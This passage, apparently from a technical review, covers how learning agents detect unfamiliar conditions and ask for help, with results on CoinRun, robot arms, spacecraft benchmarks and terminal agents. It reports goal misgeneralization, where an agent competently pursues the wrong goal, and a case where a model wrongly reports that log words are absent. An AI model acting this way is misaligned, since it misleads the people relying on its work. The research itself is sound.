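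The limit on questions depends on how much the learner can rule out in advance. Li, Littman and Walsh describe a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten patrons, a learner that only memorises outcomes may have to ask about all 1,024 possible groups. A learner that knows there is one instigator and one peacemaker, but not who they are, has 90 possible pairs to consider and needs at most 89 questions. Costa and Botelho's test for unfamiliar conditions resembles memorisation, because it treats every condition the apprentice has not seen before as unfamiliar. With the virtual hand, an agent that asked about each such condition might need 320 questions.

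An agent needs more trials to learn when the answers are noisy. Suppose a robot needs to know how often its gripper drops a new kind of object, and each trial shows only whether the object fell. The standard bound requires 738 trials to estimate the probability of a drop to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

Banning mistakes entirely can also force a learner to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose an action is safe only if certain switches are on, and the learner doesn't know which of 40 switches matter. A learner that guesses "unsafe" whenever it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that must never be wrong can need to answer "I don't know" on the order of $2^{20}$ times, or about a million. Where a mistake does little harm, guessing and being corrected is the better way to learn.

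The most doubtful assumption for a deployed agent is that the list of candidate rules includes the true one. If damp weakens the shelf and no candidate accounts for damp, the remaining candidates may all agree on a wrong answer. The robot would then act without asking, which is a missed detection.

### Asking a teacher when mistakes are permanent

A real agent rarely has a short list of rules, and it may never see the same state twice. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace the list with a measure of similarity. At each step, their agent either acts or asks a teacher (the paper's term is "mentor"), who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the teacher's answers.

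The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run is the product of its chances at every step. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each of 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of getting through all of them. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the teacher's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the run minus the agent's, and they want it to approach zero as the run gets longer. They also want the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to approach zero, because otherwise the agent could match the teacher by asking every time.

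Their main assumption, local generalization, is that knowledge carries over between similar states:

$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert$$

Here $\mu(s,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\pi^m(s)$ is the action the teacher would take there. If $L$ is 0.1 and two states are 0.2 apart, copying the teacher's action from one state to the other adds at most 0.02 to the risk of catastrophe.

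This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that asks for help at a share of steps that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the teacher is perfectly safe. They divide the possible states into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky, and the teacher's answer there tells the agent nothing about the next section.

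For instance, with a million steps, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and an $L$ of 1, the agent has no answer for at least 9,000 sections and guesses wrong in about half of them, which leads to about 450,000 wrong actions. The average risk of each wrong action is only 1 in 40,000, but the chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

However, if the teacher's behaviour belongs to a family of rules that a program can learn, Plaut and colleagues prove that one method makes both the regret and the rate of asking approach zero. The agent asks at random steps and gives more weight to the rules that match the teacher's answers. It also asks whenever the current state is too far from every earlier state in which it asked and the teacher chose the action the agent now proposes. The random questions limit how many wrong actions the agent takes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each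 one can be.

The proof relies on lessons at random times as well as on detecting unfamiliar states, because an agent can misunderstand the teacher even in states that look familiar.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions determine which states they reach later. The paper illustrates the difficulty with an agent that must choose between two unlabelled doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to none. Without help, the agent can only guess, and no later learning can undo a wrong choice.

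Many earlier guarantees compare the agent's actions with the best ones available in whatever state it has reached, so an agent that has made an irreversible mistake still counts as doing well if it acts well afterward. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent's total reward with what the teacher would have earned from the same starting point. They prove that the average shortfall per step and the rate of asking the teacher for help both approach zero, even though the agent starts with no knowledge and nobody ever resets it. Since the agent asks less and less often, the teacher can't simply be doing the work, so the agent must have learned.

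### What the assumptions demand of a real agent

The guarantee takes effect very slowly if a state has many dimensions (the separate numbers that describe it). With $n$ dimensions and $T$ steps, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table shows the effect of this growth rate, ignoring the other factors in the bound.

| Dimensions | Share of a million steps spent asking | Steps needed before the share falls to 1% |
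|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

These are upper limits, so a particular agent might ask much less often. Plaut and colleagues also expect that starting with training data, as a deployed agent normally would, could improve the bounds considerably. But the theorem gives no useful estimate of how much help a robot with a camera would need.

The assumptions also place several demands on the agent and its teacher:

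- The teacher must always be available, must answer before the agent acts, and must give the same answer whenever the same state recurs. The people who steered Chernova's robot sometimes left and sometimes right around a post would not qualify. The agent also ends up only about as safe as its teacher.
- States that the agent treats as similar must carry similar risks. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which probably indicate similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the agent's measure of similarity would have to place the two spots far apart.
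- The agent must measure these distances without error, which amounts to having a perfect detector.
- The designer must know a family of rules that includes the teacher's policy and is simple enough to learn. "Brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" is such a family. Its rules can't produce arbitrary patterns, since none of them brakes for a far obstacle but not for a near one.
- For some families, including this one, the environment must not be able to pick out exactly the states where the agent is weakest. An attacker looking for gaps might do just that.
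- The agent must observe everything that matters to the choice. Costa's apprentice did not meet this condition when its snapshots left out the position of the hand.

A perfect detector is probably the hardest of these to supply. In the same group's experiments with the video game CoinRun, several established detectors did no better than asking for help at random. In the research agenda *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut calls such theorems "conceptual signposts" for practical work and does not intend the algorithm for deployment. The theorems do prove that safety and independence are compatible in principle, though the two-doors example might suggest otherwise.

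### When nobody can answer

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has no teacher and can either follow its trained policy or abstain. When it abstains, it earns nothing and doesn't learn what the policy would have earned. Following the policy earns at most 1 per step but can lose any amount. The agent knows how far each situation is from familiar conditions, and the reward can change only gradually with distance.

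Suppose an agent faces 1,000 situations, all so unfamiliar that its policy might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. The agent gives up 1,000 in the good case if it never acts, and loses 999 in the bad case if it acts even once. Liaw and Plaut use this kind of argument to prove that when every situation is very unfamiliar, no method can guarantee that the average loss from wrong choices shrinks toward zero. They also prove that acting on the first step, however unfamiliar the situation, can make the expected loss infinite if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough.

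Between these extremes, the agent can learn by experimenting cautiously. It tries its policy in mildly unfamiliar situations, where the possible loss is limited, and stops using it wherever the results are bad. In very unfamiliar situations it always abstains. If the situations come independently from a fixed distribution, the average loss from wrong choices approaches zero. The agent learns only which situations its existing policy can handle. This is useful, but it isn't a return to learning in the usual sense, because the policy never changes and the agent doesn't get better at acting in unfamiliar conditions.

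### How long a change goes unnoticed

The guarantees for asking a teacher assume that the agent's surroundings follow fixed rules, even if many states are new. If the rules change, as on the freshly waxed floor, a robot in a familiar state has no reason to ask. It has to infer the change from evidence gathered over several steps.

The standard method is the cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced. After each reading $x_t$, the detector adds a score $\ell_t$ to a running total $C_t$:

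$$\ell_t = \log f_1(x_t) - \log f_0(x_t), \qquad C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + \ell_t)$$

Each reading has probability density $f_0$ in normal conditions and $f_1$ after the change. A reading that is twice as likely after the change adds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the total, and one that is half as likely subtracts the same amount. The total can't fall below zero, so a long normal period doesn't produce a large negative total that would hide a later change. The detector raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold $b$.

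*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives a simulated example in which the average of a noisy signal rises at step 500 by a tenth of the signal's standard deviation, too little to see on a graph. The test detects the change 60 steps after it happens with a threshold of 2, but raises a false alarm at step 112 with a threshold of 1.

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review the mathematics of this trade-off. If the designer wants at least $\gamma$ steps between false alarms on average, a threshold of $\log\gamma$ is high enough. After a change, each reading raises the total by an average of $I$, the information it carries about the change, measured in units called nats. The total therefore takes about

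$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{I}$$

steps to reach the threshold. For one false alarm per 10,000 steps and 0.1 nats per step, the delay is 9.21 / 0.1, or about 92 steps. If the agent decides 20 times a second, that is 4.6 seconds. If it errs on half its steps after the change, it makes about 46 errors before learning even begins.

| Steps between false alarms | Delay at 0.01 nats per step | Delay at 0.1 nats per step | Delay at 1 nat per step |
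|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 691 | 69 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 921 | 92 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,382 | 138 | 14 |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer, from one in 10,000 steps to one in a million, increases the detection delay by only half. A change that produces a tenth as much evidence per step takes ten times as long to detect. The formula is approximate and becomes more accurate as false alarms become rarer.

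A better detector can't remove this delay. As Halme and Koivunen explain, the cumulative-sum test has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms, if the readings are independent and the designer knows their distributions before and after the change. An agent that waits for this kind of evidence will therefore make some errors after a subtle change, however well it learns afterwards. In practice the delay is usually longer, because designers seldom know exactly how readings will look after a change they haven't seen.

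Simple detectors that compare only the latest score with a threshold can be far slower than the cumulative-sum test. Suppose a score normally averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a change raises the average to 0.45, so that each step provides about 0.1 nats of evidence. To limit false alarms to one per 10,000 steps, a simple detector needs a threshold of about 3.7. It would then take more than 1,800 steps on average to detect the change, compared with about 92 for the cumulative-sum test. For a large, sudden change, the two methods would do about equally well.

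### Restarting on detection or at random

Even a prompt alarm is useful only if learning at that moment works better than learning at some other time. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents MASTER, a general method for restarting an agent's learning when it detects a change. MASTER runs a standard learning algorithm in blocks that double in length, and schedules shorter copies of the algorithm within each block. If either of two tests finds rewards that don't fit the algorithm's predictions, MASTER discards what it has learned and starts again. The guaranteed limit on its loss grows at the best possible rate as runs get longer, even without advance information about how often conditions change.

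But the guarantee leaves open how long a run must be before the tests can work. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024) calculated this in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* One of MASTER's tests restarts learning if rewards fall far enough below the predictions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1. For a run of 100,000 steps, the formula gives a threshold of at least 11.5, so this test can't trigger a restart however much the environment changes.

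According to Gerogiannis and colleagues, MASTER's detection can work only in runs of at least 1.24 billion steps, which would take an agent making 20 decisions a second about two years. By their formulas, the test for falling rewards could fire earlier, after at least about 80 million steps. With the settings that Wei and Luo proposed for a choice between two actions, the minimum run is 143 billion steps, or more than 200 years at that rate.

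Gerogiannis and colleagues then ran simulations in which an agent repeatedly chose one of five slot machines whose average payouts changed from time to time. They measured the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best machine at that moment. The main tests lasted 100,000 steps, and the researchers averaged the results over 4,000 runs. They compared three kinds of restart:

- MASTER's restarts;
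- restarts at random, either with a 5% chance at every step or at a rate based on how often changes really occur;
- restarts triggered by a change detector designed for this kind of problem.

MASTER detected no changes. It performed about as well as the agent with a 5% chance of restarting, because its scheduled copies also switch at random. The agents with a working detector did better than both. In nearly every case they also beat the random restarts based on the true rate of change, although the detectors did not have that rate.

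This is good evidence that the timing of relearning matters. The agents made every choice themselves, so they couldn't reduce their losses by doing nothing or relying on a teacher. The shortfall also includes poor choices made while relearning, which many of the robot experiments left out.

The test still doesn't quite compare the detectors with the same amount of learning at random times. The agents that restarted at random usually did so more often. A 5% chance per step means about 5,000 restarts in a run, whereas the detectors typically triggered between one and 150. Even the random rate based on the true frequency of changes is, by design, higher than that frequency. Part of the detectors' advantage may therefore come from discarding useful knowledge less often. The test also lacks an agent that never restarts, so it doesn't show how much restarting helped.

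The detectors missed many changes. With ten evenly spaced changes, one of the detector-based agents declared an average of 8.3 changes per run when the changes were large and 1.2 when they were small. With 1,000 large changes, one every 100 steps, it declared 137. A detector needs time to gather evidence, and if the next change arrives first, the agent may never detect the previous one.

A slot machine is also a much simpler environment than a road or a workshop. A bad choice loses one payout and has no effect on the next, so an agent loses little by restarting from scratch, but a walking robot that discarded everything it had learned would fall over.

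Steady, gradual change is harder still. Gerogiannis and colleagues point out that if conditions keep changing at a rate that never slows, no algorithm can make its average loss per step approach zero. An agent with a slowly rusting joint can keep adapting, but it will always be somewhat behind, whether it learns constantly or only after an alarm.

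## Whether detectors notice the changes that cause errors

The guarantees for asking a teacher assume that the agent detects unfamiliar conditions perfectly, which no real agent does. In the video game CoinRun, moving one small object makes a trained agent fail, and most detectors miss the change.

### The coin that moved

A CoinRun agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level during training. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still crossed gaps and dodged enemies, but it ran past the coin to the wall.

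During training, "get the coin" and "go to the right end" always earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn from experience which goal was intended. When an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not afterwards, researchers call it goal misgeneralization. This error is hard for a detector to notice because the agent still acts competently and without hesitation.

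The agent can learn the right goal from suitable examples. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later collected coins anywhere. But to provide such examples, the designers have to know in advance that the coin might move, and a detector is meant for changes that nobody foresaw.

### Asking for help one step at a time

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent could avoid the error by asking for help. A second agent, trained with coins in random places, served as the teacher. At each step, the first agent either chose its own action or asked the teacher and took the teacher's action for that step only. The researchers ran every method on 1,000 levels and compared methods at equal rates of asking, because an agent that asks more often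 benefits more from the teacher's skill.

Five of the methods used the agent's own action preferences. One flagged a step when the probability of the agent's most likely action fell below a limit. The researchers set the limits from the training levels. A limit at the 20th percentile, which by definition flags 20% of steps in training, also flagged very close to 20% of steps in the new levels. Overall, then, the agent was about as confident in the new levels, where the coin was in the wrong place, as it was in training.

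The agent collected more coins with each of the five methods than it did alone. However, it rarely asked for help when it reached the coin. It mostly asked after it had missed the coin, when it got to the far wall and the level did not end.

The researchers then tried Deep-SVDD, a detector that learns only from ordinary data. It trains a network to map these data into as small a sphere as possible and scores a new input by its distance from the centre. They applied it to the screen image and, separately, to the features that the agent's network computes from the image. Both versions beat the methods based on action preferences, though the image version only barely did.

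But an agent that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step, did about as well as the Deep-SVDD versions and clearly better than the other five methods. Random requests fall throughout the level, so the teacher often steps in before the agent has passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues correctly conclude that asking for help can reduce goal misgeneralization, but the random agent's performance suggests that the benefit came from the teacher's skill, not the detectors' timing.

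### Why the coin escapes notice

The coin covers very few pixels. In a 64 by 64 pixel image, for example, a 4 by 4 coin takes up 0.4% of the screen. Backgrounds, ground colours and monsters differ much more than that between ordinary levels, and a detector has to tolerate those differences to avoid constant alarms. The coin and the middle of a level are also both familiar, and only their combination is new.

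The agent's internal features have a different weakness, which is that they may not show where the coin is. A network learns features that help it earn reward, and in training the agent could earn reward using the wall alone. To see what the features contained, Trinh and colleagues trained two more programs to decide when the teacher should act. Unlike the detectors, these programs could be trained on the changed levels. The program that received the screen image called the teacher at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that received only the agent's features called the teacher at 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it, so it apparently couldn't tell where the coin was. It had learned to call the teacher near ledges, where the coin often lay.

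This suggests that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. If so, a detector that reads those features misses the coin for the same reason the policy does. Both programs far outperformed every other method, including asking at random, which shows that much better timing was possible, but a deployed agent can't be trained on a change that hasn't happened yet.

### Handing over for the rest of the level

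Plaut reports a follow-up experiment by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026). Once the agent asks for help, the teacher plays the rest of the level, on the reasoning that a teacher should keep control where mistakes are costly. The methods for deciding when to ask include a threshold on the highest action probability, Deep-SVDD on images and on features, and an ensemble. In the baseline, a random choice at the start of each level determines whether the teacher plays all of it.

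Average returns range from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so even the agent alone collects the coin in more than 80% of levels, presumably because the coin often lies in its path. The best possible timing could add only about 14 coins per 100 levels.

With the random baseline, the return rises in a straight line as the teacher plays more levels. Suppose, in round numbers, that the agent averages 8.3 alone and the teacher averages 9.5:

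| Share of levels the teacher plays | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3 |
| A quarter | 8.6 |
| Half | 8.9 |
| Three quarters | 9.2 |
| All | 9.5 |

A detector is useful only if it beats this line when the agent asks equally often. Neither the ensemble nor Deep-SVDD beat it. The two best methods were the simple limit on action probability and a rule that gives the agent a small fixed chance of asking at every step. Plaut describes even these as moderately successful at best.

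The fixed-chance rule needs no information about the coin, because failed levels last longer and so give the agent more chances to ask the teacher. If the chance of asking is 0.2% per step, an agent that finds the coin within 50 steps has about a 10% chance of asking before it gets there. An agent that misses the coin and stands at the wall for 1,000 steps has an 86% chance of asking, and the teacher then walks back and collects the coin.

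Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall does no harm. If the wall killed the agent, the teacher would usually arrive too late. Plaut suggests testing the methods on levels where the wall is deadly.

The limit on action probability may depend on the same luck. In the 2024 experiment, low confidence made the agent ask for help mostly at the wall, and each request covered only one step, so it would have needed many requests to get back to the coin. In the 2026 version, one request is enough. This would explain why the limit did worse than random asking in the first experiment but was among the best methods in the second.

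Neither experiment measures learning. The agent's policy stays fixed from one level to the next, so every additional coin comes from the teacher's actions, and without the teacher the agent would run past the next coin as before. Trinh and colleagues leave learning from the teacher's actions to future work, as does Plaut.

### Telling harmless novelty from dangerous novelty

A detector can also notice a change and still do little to prevent errors. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts in normal conditions. They then altered the box in five ways and recorded 100 attempts with each alteration. A drop counted as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or fell onto the table from more than 10 cm.

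A detector needs a definition of what counts as unknown. The strictest definition covers everything the agent did not meet in training, including conditions it could handle by generalising. Other definitions depend on how similar the new conditions are to those in training. Designers can measure similarity between single states, between whole sequences of states and actions, or between the ways the environment responds to an action. They can also compare a physical property such as friction, the meaning of a scene, the expected reward or the task itself. A detector built on one definition may miss changes that a detector built on another would catch.

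Haider and colleagues built a detector for each of the first three kinds of similarity. One measures the distance to the nearest training state. Another predicts several steps ahead from the recent sequence. The third, PEDM, uses an ensemble of networks to predict the next state from the current state and action.

The three detectors were first scored by AUROC, the usual measure. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen step from changed conditions than to a randomly chosen step from normal ones. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. All three averaged about 0.90.

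Next they asked whether the alarms came in time. They set each alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of scores in normal conditions. They then replayed every attempt that ended in a dangerous drop, freezing the arm earlier and earlier until the drop no longer happened. An alarm counted as timely only if it came before the last moment when freezing the arm would have prevented the drop. The table gives the results for PEDM, the best of the three, with alarm rates converted to counts.

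| Change | Successful attempts | Dangerous drops | Preventable by freezing | AUROC | Timely alarms | Alarms in attempts without a drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 14 | 52 | 51 | 0.99 | 51 | 47 of 48 |
| Box 20 times heavier | 82 | 30 | 30 | 0.78 | 13 | 39 of 70 |
| Sphere instead of box | 56 | 36 | 32 | 0.98 | 29 | 63 of 64 |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 | 0.77 | 9 | 46 of 88 |
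| Box that moves by itself | 44 | 68 | 27 | 0.98 | 20 | 32 of 32 |

Altogether, PEDM gave timely warning of 122 of the 198 drops, but it also raised an alarm in 227 of the 302 attempts without a drop. It flagged nearly every attempt with the large box and the sphere. It correctly detected that these objects were unfamiliar, but this didn't help predict which attempts would end in a drop.

A detector can have a high AUROC with little or no gain in safety, because AUROC treats every step in changed conditions as one the detector should flag. An alarm during a successful attempt therefore raises the AUROC, and high detector scores after the box has already fallen count as much as earlier ones.

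With the heavy box, the alarm came in time for 43% of the drops, but it also went off in 56% of the attempts without a drop. Freezing the arm at the start of a random 56% of attempts would have prevented about 17 drops, while PEDM would have prevented 13. The detector's apparent benefit here therefore comes only from acting less. Only 18 of the 100 heavy-box attempts failed, so at least 21 of the 39 attempts with needless alarms would have succeeded.

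The heavy box is hard to detect because the arm's readings cover only positions and movements. The extra weight doesn't show until the arm starts to lift, and by then there may be little time left. Many of the alarms may also be false. If the steps are independent, a 50-step attempt has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm at this threshold.

With the moving box, the fallback of freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 drops. PEDM warned in time for 20 of them, which is 74% of the preventable drops but only 29% of the total. A better fallback might therefore have helped more than a better detector.

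Haider and colleagues conclude that detectors of unfamiliarity are "overly sensitive but not very specific". They never had a detector stop the arm and then counted the remaining drops, so the figures show only the drops that stopping could have prevented. They also left the policy unchanged, so the experiment doesn't test whether an alarm would have led to useful learning.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) tries to distinguish dangerous unfamiliar conditions from harmless ones by combining two signals. The first rises when several observations in a row are unfamiliar, since a robot can often handle one unfamiliar observation but may not recover from a series. The second measures how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. The method needs only a few successful runs and no examples of failure.

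This should reduce alarms about novelty that the policy handles with confidence. But the first signal uses the policy's own internal features, and the CoinRun agent's features seem to leave out the coin. The agent also rarely became uncertain as it passed the coin, so both signals might have stayed low. Danger also doesn't always involve anything new. In Cai and colleagues' driving test, the car ahead turned suddenly and the detector raised no alarm.

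### Which changes current detectors catch

In OOD-RL-Bench, published in July 2026, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on one agent they had trained to land a simulated spacecraft. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, then tested them on 20 runs with each of nine kinds of change. Each change began a third of the way through a 500-step run.

In the table, the false alarm rate is the share of steps in unchanged runs that would trigger an alarm if the threshold were low enough to flag 95% of the changed steps. The delays use each detector's own threshold instead. A delay of 334 steps means the detector never fired before the run ended.

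| Change | Best AUROC | False alarm rate of the best-scoring detector | Its delay (steps) | Shortest delay of any detector (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Readings drop to zero at random | 0.998 | 0% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Engine control sticks | 0.919 | 51% | 45 | 32 |
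| Every movement exaggerated | 0.927 | 17% | 297 | 27 |
| Movements gradually exaggerated | 0.869 | 49% | 326 | 81 |
| Readings arrive late | 0.697 | 85% | 323 | 73 |
| Movements exaggerated only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 88% | 334 | 146 |

Detectors catch corrupted readings almost at once. They are much worse at detecting changes in how the craft responds to its controls, especially intermittent ones. Late readings are hard to detect because each one is an ordinary reading from an earlier moment.

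Small changes are also harder to detect. PEDM scored 0.927 when every movement was 2.2 times its normal size, but only 0.608 when movements were 15% too large. In the 15% case, flagging 95% of the changed steps would also have meant flagging 70% of the normal ones.

The delays depend heavily on the threshold. PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but the longest average delay, 272 steps. Its threshold was the highest score it had given to a separate set of normal data, so it rarely fired under any conditions. A detector that uses summaries of the last few readings, such as their average and spread, fired after 49 steps on average. For the exaggerated movements, it was almost as accurate as PEDM (0.899) and fired 270 steps sooner.

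For the two hardest changes, the fastest detectors had AUROCs of 0.533 and 0.470, about the same as guessing, so their early alarms are little evidence that they detected the changes. The detector that scored 0.470 was a cumulative-sum test, which averaged only 0.495 across all nine changes. Its proven speed doesn't carry over to the benchmark, where it had only normal data to work with.

The benchmark doesn't show which changes cause errors. Mittag and colleagues made five of the nine changes, including the four that detectors caught almost perfectly, by editing recordings after the flight, so the craft never had to fly with those faulty readings. The other four faults were active during the flight, but the results don't include how often the craft crashed. The results also come from only one simulated task and one trained policy.

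### Why scores need comparing at the same time step

A landing craft loses height and speed during a run, and this alone makes many detectors' scores drift. Since the change always came at step 166, comparing scores before and after it also compares early steps with late ones. A detector that only output the step number would get a perfect AUROC of 1.

Mittag and colleagues therefore paired each changed run with an unchanged run from the same starting conditions and compared the two at the same step. The step counter would then score 0.5, as it should. The score of one real detector, which measures how quickly similar sequences of states diverge, fell from 0.901 to 0.539. Under the old comparison, it had scored 0.812 even on runs with no change. PEDM's score fell only from 0.935 to 0.874, so most of it reflected real detection of the changes.

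An agent that used such a drifting score to decide when to learn might return to learning late in every run, regardless of conditions. A deployed agent can't compare itself with a copy running in unchanged conditions, so developers have to find this fault in testing.

### The November 2026 results

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same comparison to test fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten separately trained policies for each. Their new detector, ACTI, trains one model to predict the next state and another to work backwards to the previous one. It then compares how likely each model finds the step that has just happened:

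$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

Here $q_f$ is the forward model's probability density and $q_r$ the backward model's. The idea is that a step which is merely hard to predict will tend to trouble both models, so the difference should change less than it would after a real fault. ACTI then measures how far $i_t$ is from its usual value at that point in a run:

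$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

If $i_t$ normally averages 2 at step 300 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 3.5 gives $z_t = 3$. The final score is the average of the last 20 values of $z_t$.

ACTI had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM, and it scored a step in 1.7 microseconds, compared with PEDM's 222. If an agent stopped to learn every time ACTI flagged a step, a threshold low enough to flag 95% of the changed steps would also make it stop on 12.8% of the normal ones.

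Mittag and colleagues recommend using only the forward model. That version raised alarms sooner than the one that also had a backward model, and its AUROC was not significantly different. In a test at one level of severity, averaging over 20 steps instead of using single steps added 0.040 to the AUROC, and correcting for the point in the run added 0.009. Giving the models the agent's action added 0.010 on average across all levels. Correcting for the point in the run assumes that every run starts afresh and follows a similar course, which may not hold for a robot that works all day on varied jobs.

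The new study also confirms that the timing fault is common. Mittag and colleagues treated the later part of unchanged runs as if a fault had occurred, and eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to detect a fault there.

The average of 0.958 covers only four kinds of change: noise, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift in the readings, and stuck controls. The researchers chose these before testing any detector, because they were the only kinds whose severity could be controlled reliably in all six tasks. Late readings and movements that change only with certain actions, the two kinds that were hardest to detect in July, each failed this requirement in four tasks. The higher average therefore doesn't show that detectors have improved on the changes they were most likely to miss.

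## Language-model agents in changed computer environments

A detector for a simulated spacecraft can learn what is normal from recordings of ordinary flights, but this is harder for an agent built on a language model, a network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model reads a task and writes a command or picks a button to click. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before choosing its next action. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while the agent is in use.

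### Learning with fixed weights

A language-model agent can change its behaviour without changing its weights, because its actions also depend on its context. It can explore a new website before starting a task and keep notes on how the site works. It can also store past experience in a memory and retrieve it for later tasks, or receive feedback on the results of its earlier actions. Developers can also change the weights by retraining the model later.

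Memory lets an agent adapt without retraining, but it can cause errors when conditions change. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that a summary written months ago can override fresh evidence. An agent can also save a procedure that worked once and repeat it where it no longer fits.

Some methods adjust a few numbers during use and leave the rest of the model alone. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation for LLM Agents via Environment Interaction*, add a small vector $\delta$ just before the model chooses each word:

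$$\text{scores} = (H + \delta)\,W^{T}$$

$H$ is the output of the model's last hidden layer, and $W$ converts it into a score for every possible next word. At each step, the method changes the vector $\delta$ slightly to make the text already in the context more likely. If a website labels its search button "Go", the agent becomes more likely to write "Go" than "Search". The method resets $\delta$ to zero before the next task, so these changes don't carry over. With one open model, the method raised the success rate by between 1 and 3.6 percentage points on four sets of tasks.

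### What counts as unfamiliar

The training text is so broad that it's hard to tell which conditions fall outside it. A new website may use only ordinary menus, and a command that appears in thousands of manuals may behave differently on one machine. Developers who build an agent on another company's model usually can't inspect the training text, so they need some other sign that the agent should stop and learn.

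One such sign is the model's uncertainty. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, note that a language model's probabilities are often poorly calibrated, so answers it rates as 90% likely are not right 90% of the time. The probabilities can still help predict which answers are correct. The researchers avoid numerical thresholds and treat a model's decision to quit a task as a sign of uncertainty.

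Another sign is an action that has a different result from the one the agent expected. This is easiest to detect when there is an error message, but an agent can make a serious mistake without triggering one. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical scheduling agent. A patient asks it to keep an appointment until it has confirmed a new one, but the agent cancels the old appointment first and then can't find another. A monitor that checks only for technical errors would miss this mistake because the cancellation itself succeeds.

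*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) counts a change in the environment as novel only if it breaks an assumption behind a solution that used to work. Making a folder read-only, for example, matters only to an agent that plans to write there. This definition doesn't require knowing what was in the training text.

### Breaking one assumption

Singh and colleagues tested terminal agents, which work by typing commands into a computer. They automated the construction of the tests with GPT-5.5, a model that OpenAI released in 2026:

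1. GPT-5.5 attempts a task eight times. If it succeeds at least once, the system lists the assumptions behind its solutions.
2. The system changes the environment so that one assumption fails. The instructions and the standard for success stay the same, and the agent is not told about the change.
3. The system keeps the changed task only if a known solution to the original task now fails, an adapted solution works, and GPT-5.5 succeeds at least once in eight new attempts.

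In one task, the agent counts the log-file lines that contain words such as ERROR. The changed version stores the same text in a different encoding, with an extra zero byte between letters, so the usual search finds nothing. In one run, the smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, treated the zero counts as suspicious, inspected the bytes and decoded the files correctly. In another, the stronger GPT-5.5 also treated the zero counts as suspicious, but it repeated the search and reported that the words were absent.

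The researchers gave seven models five attempts at each of 345 pairs of original and changed tasks. The table covers the largest set, which has 140 pairs. Its last column shows the share of attempts at changed tasks in which the agent repeated an approach that had already failed, or tried a trivial variation of it.

| Model | Success on original tasks | Success on changed tasks | Repeated a failed approach |
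|---|---|---|---|
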